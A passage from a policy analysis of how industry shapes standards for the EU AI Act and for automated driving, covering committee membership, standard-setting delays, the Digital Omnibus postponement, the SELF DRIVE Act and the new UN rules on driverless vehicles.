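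This decision concerned the Commission's conduct, because CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, so it does not establish that JTC 21 is balanced. Anjinho also did not find that companies had captured it.

### The case for industry's role

The Commission's main defence is that standards need technical knowledge, and companies hold much of it. Companies are also the main users of the resulting standards. The argument is stronger for frontier AI, because only the developer can see how its unreleased models behave. But this is a better reason to consult companies than to let them write the standards. For the EU's code of practice, independent experts consulted companies but did the drafting themselves.

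Technical knowledge also doesn't settle how much risk or bias the public should accept. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, concluded that neither the AI Act nor its standards are likely to answer the hard legal and political questions the Act raises. Karen Yeung and a co-author, Shaw, want the Commission to oversee politically contested digital standards itself, through "common specifications", according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no current plans to write such specifications for AI, but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

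Defenders also point out that the votes belong to national bodies rather than companies. EUbusiness reported that the Commission considers these bodies best placed to run an inclusive process with balanced consultation. National voting does limit the influence of any one firm, particularly a foreign one, but it limits the influence of industry as a whole less when the national committees resemble the French, British and Dutch ones.

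Anyone may object to a draft during the public enquiry, but by then the committee has settled the structure of the text and most of its compromises, and under the fast-track rules for AI standards it can defer comments to the next version. The Commission starts its review earlier. In February 2025 about a dozen officials examined all the draft standards for the AI Act and found problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were. Seven officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, so the committee hears from at least one well-informed party with no commercial interest.

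### The cost of taking part

National bodies charge membership fees, and experts usually pay their own travel costs. The fees are trivial for a multinational, but at a March 2026 hearing Guido De Jongh of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) called them a barrier for non-commercial participants. His remark was recorded by the EESC (2026), the EU's advisory committee of employers, workers and civil society.

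Time is probably the greater barrier. One participant from a non-profit told the Observatory that it took nine months to get access to documents. An officer on a national AI committee said that about twenty people really follow the work and at most five write the standards. A company that can pay someone to work on standards full time has far more influence on such a committee than one seat would normally give it.

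The EU subsidises four groups that represent interests other than big business. The European Commission put its average annual grants at €1.65 million for the small-business body SBS, €1.37 million for the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 for the trade union confederation ETUC. The total of about €4.2 million a year covers standards on every subject from toys to machinery. ANEC has placed experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, while ECOS mostly monitors the work. None of the four has an automatic right to attend SC 42, where many of the texts begin.

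Newcomers also have trouble finding out whom to talk to. ETUC's inclusiveness newsletter refers readers with questions about a particular project to their national standards body, so a charity worried about a clause may never learn who drafted it.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on European standards that would widen participation for smaller firms, according to *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026). *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) also lists new requirements on transparency and inclusivity. In their *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (3 December 2026), SBS and two other business associations welcome the proposal's aims but call for stronger representation of small firms.

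### Which forms of capture the records support

| Committee | Who votes | What is public about the participants |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 2846 | About 30 organisations, one vote each | Number of voting organisations; employers of the officers |
| UL 4600 | Nearly 40 members | Presence of consumer and government representatives |
| ISO road vehicles (TC 22) | Countries | Member countries and officers |
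| SC 42 | Countries | Member countries and officers |
| JTC 21 | Countries, partly weighted by population | No official list; an incomplete outside count |

The two American standards gave organisations or individual members a direct vote. UL 4600 is the only one of the five standards with a record of consumer representatives voting. JTC 21 has had more public scrutiny than any of the car committees, so its reputation for corporate dominance may partly reflect an attempt to count its corporate members. The record doesn't show that ISO's road-vehicle experts were a more balanced group.

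Industry set the agenda for automated-driving standards. Intel brought the project to IEEE, and the eleven companies applied to ISO. In Europe, by contrast, the Commission chose the ten topics in its request for AI standards. Companies may have more say over what SC 42 takes up, but the identity of a few officers is weak evidence for that.

The records are strongest on who supplies the first draft. Mobileye's formula and the eleven companies' paper were the starting points for two of the car documents. For AI, a progress chart from CEN and CENELEC showed that more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled ISO/IEC ones. Seven of those ISO/IEC standards had a named editor, and six of the editors worked for companies. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who long took part in standards work, explained that drafting often starts with an empty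 page and an open call for contributions, so a company can submit its existing internal policy. Frontier developers already have such policies in their safety frameworks. A first draft can still be passed over, as ISO/IEC 42001 was.

It is harder to show that companies weakened a text. The membership record shows that competing firms held votes on IEEE 2846, but not who proposed the cuts to it. In AI, an anonymous expert who sat on both SC 42 and JTC 21 said that ISO/IEC standards often contain recommendations where Europe needs requirements, and blamed lobbying. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, said on the record that many stakeholders prefer best practice to "enforceable requirements". His statement establishes a motive for weakening standards, but the evidence that companies did so in SC 42 comes from that one anonymous expert.

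No one has proved that companies deliberately blocked standards in either field. A company that wanted to stall a standard and one that sincerely disagreed with it would file similar objections, and the year lost over ISO/IEC 42001 is consistent with either. Minutes showing who objected, for which employer, and what reasons they gave would help tell the two apart. Corporate Europe Observatory requested such minutes, among other papers, but did not get them.

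## How long the documents took

The year that JTC 21 lost over ISO/IEC 42001 was part of a longer delay. In May 2023 the Commission gave CEN and CENELEC about two years to write standards for the AI Act, and 41 months later only one of the standards had legal effect. Car standards were often slow too.

### The car documents

| Document | Start | First publication | Interval | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
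| ISO 26262 (faults in electronics) | November 2005 | November 2011 | 72 months | Second edition, December 2018 |
| ISO 21448 (hazards without a fault) | About 2016 | January 2019, as a Publicly Available Specification | About 3 years | International Standard since June 2022 |
| *Safety First for Automated Driving* | Autumn 2018 | July 2019 | About 9 months | Source for the next two documents |
| ISO/TR 4804 | July 2019 | December 2020 | 17 months | Gave way to ISO/TS 5083 in April 2025 |
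| ISO/TS 5083 | July 2019 | April 2025 | 69 months | Due for revision since December 2025 |
| IEEE 2846 (driving assumptions) | December 2019 | April 2022 | 28 months | Amendment in 2025 |
| UL 4600 (safety cases) | April 2018 | April 2020 | 24 months | Third edition, 2023 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (AI in road vehicles) | About 2021–22 | December 2024 | About 3 years | Six-year term ends in 2030 |

Each interval starts when somebody had clearly set out to write the document or had supplied its first text, whichever came first. ISO 26262 is counted from the first meeting of ISO's working group, and the 2019 paper from the formation of the companies' team. The paper's two ISO successors are counted from the paper, because the committee began with the paper's text. IEEE 2846 is counted from Intel's announcement, and UL 4600 from the talk that led to the project. The start dates for ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS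 8800 are estimates of when ISO's work began, so their intervals are given in years.

Other starting points would give different intervals. Measuring from Mobileye's 2017 paper roughly doubles the time for IEEE 2846, and measuring from the Technical Report shortens the time for ISO/TS 5083 to 52 months.

### Why some took longer

The two fastest standards, UL 4600 and IEEE 2846, came from organisations where countries do not vote. UL also had a single lead contributor, and IEEE's group finished in 28 months despite changing its plan.

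Starting from an existing text helps, but an international committee still takes years. ISO 26262 took six years, although it adapted IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. ISO took 41 months to turn its own specification into the International Standard ISO 21448, partly because the new edition covered higher levels of automation.

Requirements seem to matter more. ISO/TR 4804 and ISO/TS 5083 covered the same subject, and the same committee developed both from the same company paper. ISO/TR 4804, which only provides information, took 17 months, and ISO/TS 5083, which contains requirements, took another 52. A delegation can let a doubtful sentence pass in a Technical Report because nobody has to comply with it. If the sentence becomes a requirement, the delegation's own carmakers may have to change how they work. However, ISO/TS 5083 was also broader, so requirements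 can't explain all of the extra time.

The helpful conditions also tended to occur together in these projects. UL 4600 had a small drafting team and no national delegations, and ISO/TR 4804 started from a ready text and contained no requirements. Eight documents are too few to separate the effects of these conditions.

### The European request

ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, took a little over three years, from about 2020 to December 2023. That is quick for an International Standard with requirements, but the drafters started with the headings and extensive wording that ISO's management-system standards share.

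JTC 21 had less existing work to draw on and less time. The Commission's May 2023 request covered ten subjects and set an April 2025 deadline. *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request*, a CEN-CENELEC presentation from the committee, includes the question of how to write solid harmonised standards in two years instead of the usual three to five. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, noted in a 2025 newsletter post that the Commission had asked for standards in areas with no established practice. ETUC reported in September 2024 that the committee had also declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO/IEC.

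That same month CEN and CENELEC told the Commission about "significant delays". In April 2025 they said the work would extend into 2026, according to Euronews (2025). Two months later the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the request and moved the deadline to 31 August 2025, ten weeks away. The standards bodies, which had already said they could not finish by then, missed it.

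JTC 21's secretariat told national governments that the standards were delayed because they were complex and the first of their kind, agreement took time, and many of the experts who had joined were new to drafting standards (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025, slides). Critics of industry influence want more outsiders on the committee, but this could add to the delay because outsiders are more likely to need time to learn the procedure.

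### The acceleration package

On 30 September 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC postponed all new JTC 21 projects outside the Commission's request until the working groups had dealt with the comments from the public enquiries on the requested standards, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). In mid-October, the boards allowed drafts that passed their enquiry to skip the Formal Vote, and assigned a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The aim was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

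Many of the people working on the standards objected to the decision. Bertuzzi (2025), in *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts*, reported strong opposition from specialists and called the decision unprecedented. The next day, MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reported that the leaders of several projects had written a letter arguing that handing drafts to handpicked experts broke the standards bodies' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. Law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) identified the drafts as those on trustworthiness, datasets and bias, where agreement had been hard to reach.

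CEN-CENELEC replied that the working groups would still see and comment on each draft before the enquiry, which remained open to everyone. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the Commission pressed for the "long-overdue" standards at a session in late 2025. JTC 21's chair then drew up a plan to carry out the decisions while taking the experts' concerns into account.

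The boards had a real problem because six drafts were badly late and companies were due to face legal duties the following August. But the objectors had a practical worry too. A small group can write faster because fewer people argue with it, but the same arguments may come up again when the countries vote.

### EN 18286 and the other nine subjects

The quality management standard, which the small group did not write, soon showed how that can happen. Its working group agreed on the text unanimously on 14 October 2025, but when the enquiry closed in January, the draft had failed both tests, the number of countries in favour and their share of the population. It also drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The experts scheduled five days in London in March to go through disputed replies.

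CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026 and wrote that month, in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), that the standard "changes everything". The Commission listed it in the Official Journal on 14 October.

Almost 29 of the 41 months between the request and the listing passed before the working group agreed on a text. The enquiry and its preparation took about three and a half months, the comments and final approval five and a half, and the Commission's listing three. Skipping the Formal Vote can therefore save only a small part of the total. EN 18286 could not skip the vote, because it had failed its enquiry.

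The other nine subjects were further behind. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, reported that one standard had been listed and the rest were still in development.

| Requested subject | Main document | Latest recorded step, to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft went to the Commission in December 2025 |
| Datasets | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | Drafts due at the Commission by 15 June 2026 |
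| Logging | prEN 18229-1, with ISO/IEC 24970 | Enquiry on the European draft began 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development, July 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | German enquiry closed 7 October 2026 |
| Accuracy, and robustness (two subjects) | Formerly prEN 18229-2 | Committee stage ended May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry began 7 May 2026 |
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Listed 14 October 2026 |
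| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development, July 2026 |

The number 18229-2 is repeated because the drafts were reorganised. In February, one draft still covered logging, transparency and human oversight, while part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. In May, the Serbian standards body's catalogue entry, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), still had accuracy and robustness in its title, but by July Portail Qualité listed logging, transparency and human oversight as three separate parts.

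Work on the logging draft began on 9 April 2024, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and its enquiry was due to start in February 2025. The enquiry started more than 15 months late, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026). In January 2026, the working group finished a version that also covered transparency and human oversight, and sent it to the Commission for review. More than three months of the delay came after the experts had agreed on that text, while the Commission reviewed it and the committee split it up. The cybersecurity draft's enquiry started about eight months late, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026).

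The package may have sped up the drafting, but some of these drafts might have moved without it. The boards' target was the last quarter of 2026. Three weeks into that quarter, only one standard was listed, and the working group had settled its text before the package took effect.

### The law waits for the standards

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Companies could have complied without harmonised standards, but that would have been harder and more expensive.

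The EU postponed the duties instead. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the first date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by a year, to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament lists the late standards among the reasons, along with delays in setting up national authorities. The change entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

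The committee's slow work had thus helped to delay the law. Any company that dislikes a legal duty therefore has a reason to welcome delays in the standard that goes with it, whether or not anyone on JTC 21 acted on that reason.

The new dates leave little time. EN 18286 took exactly a year from the working group's agreement to its listing. At the same pace, drafts that entered enquiry in May 2026 would be listed around spring 2027. A draft that the experts had still not agreed on in December 2026 would be listed at about the time the first duties begin, leaving companies no time to adopt it. The Commission's request also expires on 28 February 2027, so it will probably need another extension.

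### Four generations of Claude

AI developers released several generations of models while Europe produced one listed standard. When the Commission made its request in May 2023, Anthropic was selling the first generation of Claude and OpenAI was selling GPT-4. By October 2026, Anthropic had released Claude 2, 3, 4 and 5, and OpenAI had reached GPT-6. Anthropic therefore released a new whole-number version about every 10 months, and OpenAI about every 20. Including intermediate releases such as Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o would make the count much higher.

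The effect of slow standard-setting depends on what a standard contains. The procedures that EN 18286 requires make as much sense for Claude 5 as for Claude 1. A standard that prescribed particular tests for dangerous capabilities would go out of date much faster, because a test that challenges one generation of models may be trivial for the next. Slow standard-setting therefore pushes committees towards process standards, regardless of what companies want.

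### A forecast from a handful of projects

Five documents contain requirements and needed approval from more than a simple majority of countries: ISO 26262, ISO 21448 in its final form, ISO/TS 5083, ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286. They took between 38 months and a little over six years, counting EN 18286 up to its adoption. If a future standard's duration came from the same distribution as those of n earlier standards, it would fall between their shortest and longest with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is two-thirds for five documents. Even on generous assumptions, a forecast of three to six years would be wrong one time in three.

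The assumptions are generous because all five projects finished. JTC 21 started on ten subjects under the same request, and nine were still unfinished when EN 18286 gained legal effect. EN 18286's 38 months to adoption is the best result of the ten and should not be treated as typical. Smith lists other late European standards, including a cement standard whose revision took more than a decade, but he chose them because they were late, so they can't show how common such delays are.

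| Possible document on frontier AI | Earliest start | Closest precedents | Likely publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| American standard (INCITS 594) | June 2026 | UL 4600 and IEEE 2846 | Mid-2028 to 2029 |
| ISO/IEC Technical Report | 2027 | ISO/TR 4804 | Mid-2028 to 2029 |
| ISO/IEC standard with requirements | 2027 | The five documents above | 2030 to 2033 |
| Harmonised European standard | 2027, if the Commission asks | EN 18286 | Mid-2030 to 2033 |

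The American project has the best chance of an early result because it doesn't need other countries to agree and can start from the developers' frameworks. But the estimate for it is based on only two precedents, and both left out the hardest question, how much risk is acceptable. A committee that tried to settle that question for frontier AI would probably take longer.

As of October 2026, the European Commission had still not requested a standard for general-purpose models. JTC 21 can't easily start one on its own, because the boards decided to postpone projects outside the existing request. If the Commission asked in January 2027 and the work went as fast as it did for EN 18286, the standard would be listed in June 2030. The EU's code of practice could shorten the drafting by supplying a text, but the standard would still have to go through the enquiry and the Commission's review. An international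 standard is likely to take three to six years, and at the recent pace of releases, developers would bring out between two and seven more generations of models in that time.

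## When automated-driving standards became binding

No US federal rule requires makers of automated vehicles to follow ISO 26262, ISO/TS 5083 or UL 4600. Elsewhere, governments themselves wrote most of the rules that are binding or close to taking effect, using terms that also appear in the industry's documents.

### Why the United States did not mandate them

Autonomy Global's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability* explains that American carmakers certify their own vehicles against National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) standards, whereas in some other countries a regulator must authorise a new technology before anyone can sell it. NHTSA's standards cover brakes, mirrors and airbags, but not how well a computer drives. A company therefore needs no federal permission to add an automated driving system to an otherwise ordinary car.

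In December 2020, NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* asked the public how the agency might adopt ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or UL 4600, with or without changes. It treated all three as process measures and contrasted them with engineering measures, meaning metrics, thresholds and test procedures for how a car senses, perceives, plans and controls its movement.

The main legal obstacle was that a federal safety standard must be objective, which a federal appeals court has held to mean that it relies on measurements others can repeat. A braking test qualifies because two laboratories should measure nearly the same stopping distance for the same car. But two assessors may reasonably disagree about whether the argument in a safety case holds, so a federal standard that simply required a "sound" safety case under UL 4600 could be challenged as not objective.

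NHTSA also worried that if it set a standard too early, the standard might measure the wrong thing and give the public false confidence. The agency had experienced the problems of acting too early in the 1970s, when a court suspended parts of its braking standard for heavy lorries because the new antilock systems had proved unreliable.

The notice gave more space to voluntary measures. By June 2020, 23 developers had published safety self-assessments, in which each company chose what to disclose. NHTSA also suggested adding automated driving to its consumer ratings. These ratings had helped to spread electronic stability control, which 29 per cent of model year 2006 vehicles had before any standard required it. But ratings only help people choose which car to buy, and pedestrians can't choose which company's robotaxis they encounter.

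Companies and safety groups wanted different things from NHTSA. Intel's Jack Weast urged the agency to build on the IEEE work. Carmakers generally favoured guidance that left them free to choose their methods. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a coalition of consumer groups and insurers, has long argued that voluntary guidance is inadequate and that the agency should set minimum performance requirements. This would differ from making UL 4600 compulsory, because a car could satisfy every prompt in UL 4600 and still fail a performance test.

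### Widen and Koopman's critique

The strongest case for mandatory conformance came from William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, the lead technical contributor to UL 4600. In *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation and Trust* (2022), they criticised companies that ask the public to trust their vehicles but do not commit to following safety standards that their own industry helped write. They argued that companies should be willing to promise to follow the standards if they describe good engineering, and that a company that thinks they are wrong or unsuitable can explain where and why it departs from them.

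Koopman clearly favors UL 4600, but the argument applies equally to ISO 26262, which carmakers routinely include in their contracts with suppliers. If a carmaker requires its chip supplier to conform to a standard but won't promise the same to the people in its cars, it should explain why.

Companies have a reasonable defence for not publicly promising to follow a 281-page standard. If they made that promise, an injured person's lawyer could search the standard for any requirement the company had not met, including ones that had nothing to do with the crash. A careful company might therefore follow the standard closely and still avoid saying so. But a careless company would say nothing either, so outsiders can't tell the two apart. Widen and Koopman's complaint is a fair criticism of how little the public can verify, though a company's refusal to commit is weak evidence that its cars are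 dangerous.

### Recalls and exemptions

NHTSA can act against an automated vehicle without a standard for automated driving. It can order a recall if a vehicle has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, and it treats faulty software like any other defect. It also requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated systems. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency's contacts with companies about these reports contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026.

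These powers affect what companies do. In 2026 Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its motorway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). But a recall comes after the problem has appeared on public roads.

Exemptions let NHTSA act earlier. A vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals may not meet standards written for human drivers, so its maker has to ask for an exemption, and NHTSA can attach conditions. In 2020 it allowed Nuro, a maker of small delivery vehicles with no room for people, to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. Nuro had to report crashes and submit regular reports, and NHTSA could end the exemption if Nuro broke the terms. Since June 2025 the agency has handled such cases through "operational authorizations", which it can change as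 the driving system develops. For example, a vehicle may start at low speed in one district and later get permission for higher speeds or a larger area.

For these vehicles, that is close to advance approval. NHTSA is also proposing to remove many of the reasons for applying for an exemption. Between March and June 2026 it proposed changes to five standards so that vehicles without manual controls would no longer need a gear display, windscreen wipers or a brake pedal, among other things. Each change makes sense, since a car without a driver doesn't need a clear windscreen, for example. NHTSA points out that the changes would preserve the safety performance the current standards require, which is true of braking, for example. But Nuro's exemption also required it to report how the vehicle performed in traffic, and a maker that no longer needs an exemption would no longer have to accept such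 conditions.

### The SELF DRIVE Act's safety case

The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that Representative Bob Latta introduced on 5 February, would forbid a company to sell an automated vehicle unless it had developed a safety case. The safety case would have to support the manufacturer's conclusion that the driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury. It would describe the hardware and software, the operational design domain, the hazard analysis, the tests and the "acceptance criteria used by the manufacturer". The manufacturer would therefore decide what level of risk is acceptable, as under UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083.

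The bill lists competencies that the case must explain, such as recognising the limits of the operational design domain, obeying traffic law and responding to school buses and emergency vehicles. NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to turn the duty into a federal safety standard. If it missed that date, it would have to explain why in a report to Congress. The introduced text mistakenly cites paragraph 5 for the competencies, which are in paragraph 4.

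The drafters seem to have anticipated the objectivity problem. NHTSA could set "objective content requirements" for a safety case. Anyone can check objectively whether a document contains a hazard analysis, but it is harder to write an objective test of whether the analysis is good. A court might accept a rule about the contents and reject one about the quality of the reasoning, which would leave the agency able to enforce only the presence of the required material.

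Makers would have to give NHTSA the safety case on request but would not have to submit it routinely, so a company could sell cars for years without anyone in government reading its argument. American makers don't routinely submit proof of their brakes' performance either, but NHTSA can buy a car and test its brakes. It can't judge the argument in a safety case without seeing it. Routine submission would produce thousands of pages for a limited staff to read, so requiring it only for each company's first system and for major changes might be a sensible compromise.

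The duty matters more because the bill would stop states from banning the sale of an automated vehicle whose maker had developed the required safety case. An unread safety case could thus replace a state's own decision about whether to allow a vehicle on sale. States would keep their authority over traffic law, registration and insurance. California currently requires permits for driverless vehicles, and the courts would probably have to decide how much of that permit system could remain.

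### Where the bill stands

A subcommittee of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce sent the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 to the full committee (The Lobby News, 2026). Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported the February vote as 12 to 11 but attributed it to the full committee. Debbie Dingell, the Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her support and voted against the bill, though she still expected a bipartisan law eventually. Members disagreed over the limits on states and the data companies would have to provide.

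A separate bill on automated lorries did better. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes a 62–2 vote on 22 May for a highway funding bill that includes a safety-case duty for such lorries. Despite the headline, that vote was in the transport committee, and the full House had yet to vote. The lorry's maker would have to show that it performs at least as safely as a vehicle with a human driver, whereas the SELF DRIVE Act requires only the absence of unreasonable risk. The 2019 industry paper included both ideas of "safe enough", despite the tension between them, but they are now in separate bills.

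Peters and colleagues wrote in June that committee leaders still hoped to add the SELF DRIVE Act to the highway legislation. Congress then postponed the whole package and extended the existing highway law to 11 December, according to Wilson's *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer* (2026). By early December neither safety-case duty was law. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in January 2027 lapses and has to be reintroduced. The current bill is the third SELF DRIVE Act, after versions in 2017 and 2021 (Sidley, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*).

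### NHTSA's own performance rule

On 10 March 2026, NHTSA announced a rulemaking on the performance of automated driving systems, which it expects to produce one or more federal safety standards. These would work quite differently from a safety case. Jonathan Morrison, the head of the agency, told Bloomberg in an interview carried by Claims Journal that it would first seek comments on "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them. The agency wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether their vehicles comply. Officials want to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

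Such a rule would be much easier to enforce. If a test required a car to stop for a school bus with flashing lights, NHTSA could buy the car, run the test and order a recall if the car drove past the bus. But it would be hard to choose enough tests. In 2020 NHTSA thought that an obstacle course alone would probably be inadequate for judging a driving system. A developer could train its software for the published course, and the car might still fail when a bus stopped on a bend or a lorry hid the bus's lights.

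The timetable allows a little over 34 months from announcement to final rule. UL and IEEE finished their first editions faster, but those editions set no pass marks.

### The two UN instruments

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two closely related texts on automated driving, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation. The forum works under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), but its members include countries from every continent. It needed two texts because countries regulate cars in two different ways and have signed different agreements.

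The UN Regulation falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the European Union's countries, Japan and the United Kingdom. A manufacturer seeks approval from one country's authority, and the other countries that apply the regulation must generally accept that approval. A country can opt out of a particular regulation. The Global Technical Regulation falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. A country that votes for the regulation must consider it through its own law-making process but doesn't have to adopt it.

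The American vote in favour therefore created no duty for any American company. In January, NHTSA (2026) asked for comments on the draft, including how the agency's position might relate to later domestic rules. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, supported many of the provisions as a first step but warned that several were not clear enough for a legal system that requires objective, measurable standards. That objection may suit its members, but NHTSA had described the same legal constraint in 2020.

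The start date also differs between the texts. The UN News article *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month. The 1958 agreement normally gives countries six months to object to a new regulation. An earlier regulation on automated lane-keeping, adopted in June 2020, took effect in January 2021. On the same timetable, the new UN Regulation would take effect in about January 2027.

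Their duties are largely the same. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), from a website that tracks vehicle regulations, a maker must:

- run a safety management system, meaning the responsibilities and procedures by which it manages safety over the vehicle's life;
- test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads;
- write a safety case showing that the system can safely perform the whole driving task;
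- monitor the vehicles after sale and report on their performance.

UN News adds that the safety management system must undergo audits and that vehicles must record safety data. Under the UN Regulation, an assessor also runs confirmatory tests. The European Commission's proposed guidance, a working paper from the spring of 2026 summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would let the assessor use claims in the maker's safety case to help choose scenarios. These could be inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain, and the assessor could run them in simulation. For example, the assessor could test a maker's claim that its car recognises the start of heavy rain and stops safely. Testing claims is more demanding than reading the safety case, but the tests might also miss a danger that the maker had overlooked.

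### Outcome or process?

UNECE describes the new rules as outcome-focused, but Japan's representative, who co-chaired the group that drafted them, told the forum in March that they relied more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (session record in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

UNECE describes the requirement mainly in terms of results. An automated vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human driver and must not pose an unreasonable risk. A car that crashes less often than the average driver, the benchmark in the 2019 industry paper, could still fall short of this standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones.

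But an authority can check a result only if it is measurable, and most of the detail concerns methods. The proposed guidance on testing how a car hands over control or stops safely originally mentioned numbers of test users and statistical methods for choosing them. The European Commission removed both in a revision and asked the maker to explain its choice and number of scenarios. Another proposal explains how to judge whether the tests cover enough situations and acknowledges that no single measure can robustly show this. A laboratory does not need accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the usual standard for testing laboratories.

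One late amendment set a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s², apparently for deciding which events on the road a maker must report. A car that braked that hard would trigger a report but would not fail a test. SAE International proposed a clarification for collisions during the maker's own road tests or the assessor's tests. The maker would have to analyse the cause and, if the driving system had contributed, show before approval that it had dealt with the problem. The proposal responded to actual outcomes, but it set no number of crashes that would rule out approval.

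Japan's description is therefore closer to the text. The rules require an outcome but rely mainly on process to show that the car achieves it. They are still stronger than a voluntary process standard, because under the UN Regulation a public authority or its technical service examines the evidence before the vehicle goes on sale.

The drafters acknowledge that the work is unfinished, and they asked for another three years to continue it. Their list of future topics includes changes to the safety-case and monitoring requirements, as well as remote assistance, in which control-centre staff help a car that has got stuck. Robotaxi companies already depend on remote assistance, but the first versions of the rules do not address it.

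### Europe's figure, Britain's driver and China's standard

The European Union had already adopted Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles such as shuttles and robotaxis. A footnote suggests an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, for services comparable to existing buses, lorries and cars.

How strict the European figure of one death per ten million hours is per kilometre depends on speed. In that time, a city shuttle averaging 20 kilometres an hour covers 200 million kilometres, and a coach at 100 kilometres an hour covers a billion. The 2019 industry paper put the average distance between fatal crashes on German motorways at 661 million kilometres. The European figure would therefore be stricter than that average for the coach but looser for the shuttle, which would have to cover less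 than a third of that distance per death.

The figure is not a legal limit, and a maker may use other metrics and methods if it can show that they lead to an absence of unreasonable risk compared with similar transport. A maker also couldn't verify by test driving before launch that its system met the figure. The figure is still useful because an authority can ask a maker who proposes a figure ten times looser to justify the difference. ISO/TS 5083 gives the authority no comparable figure to start from.

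Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for British roads to become safer overall. A system that is safer only than bad drivers would not meet the first aim, and the second requires the government to consider the effect on traffic as a whole. Neither aim sets a crash rate. Courts have long experience of deciding whether a person drove carefully and competently in a particular incident, but much less of applying that phrase to a fleet that makes the same decision in thousands of cars.

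China is preparing a mandatory national standard, which needs no separate law to give it legal force. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told a UN working party in January 2026 that the standard was based on the draft Global Technical Regulation but had additional and more detailed provisions. If those provisions include fixed tests, Chinese authorities will have clearer grounds for rejecting a car than the UN text provides. A major market would also have departed almost immediately from a global framework designed to prevent different national rules.

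### What regulators took from the industry's documents

The clearest case of adoption by name is the SELF DRIVE Act, which takes its definitions of levels 3, 4 and 5, and of other terms, from the April 2021 edition of SAE's J3016. If SAE International revises a definition, NHTSA has 120 days to decide whether to adopt the change, and the old definition stays in force if it refuses. The lorry bill also uses J3016. Legislators can borrow definitions without letting a private committee decide how much risk is acceptable, although the definitions still determine which vehicles the law covers.

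The safety standards themselves have had a more indirect influence. The SELF DRIVE Act requires a safety case but does not mention UL 4600 or any ISO standard. The UN texts combine safety cases, safety management systems and operational design domains, all of which appear in the industry's documents. But they also use some different terms, such as "mitigated risk condition" where the industry usually writes "minimal risk condition".

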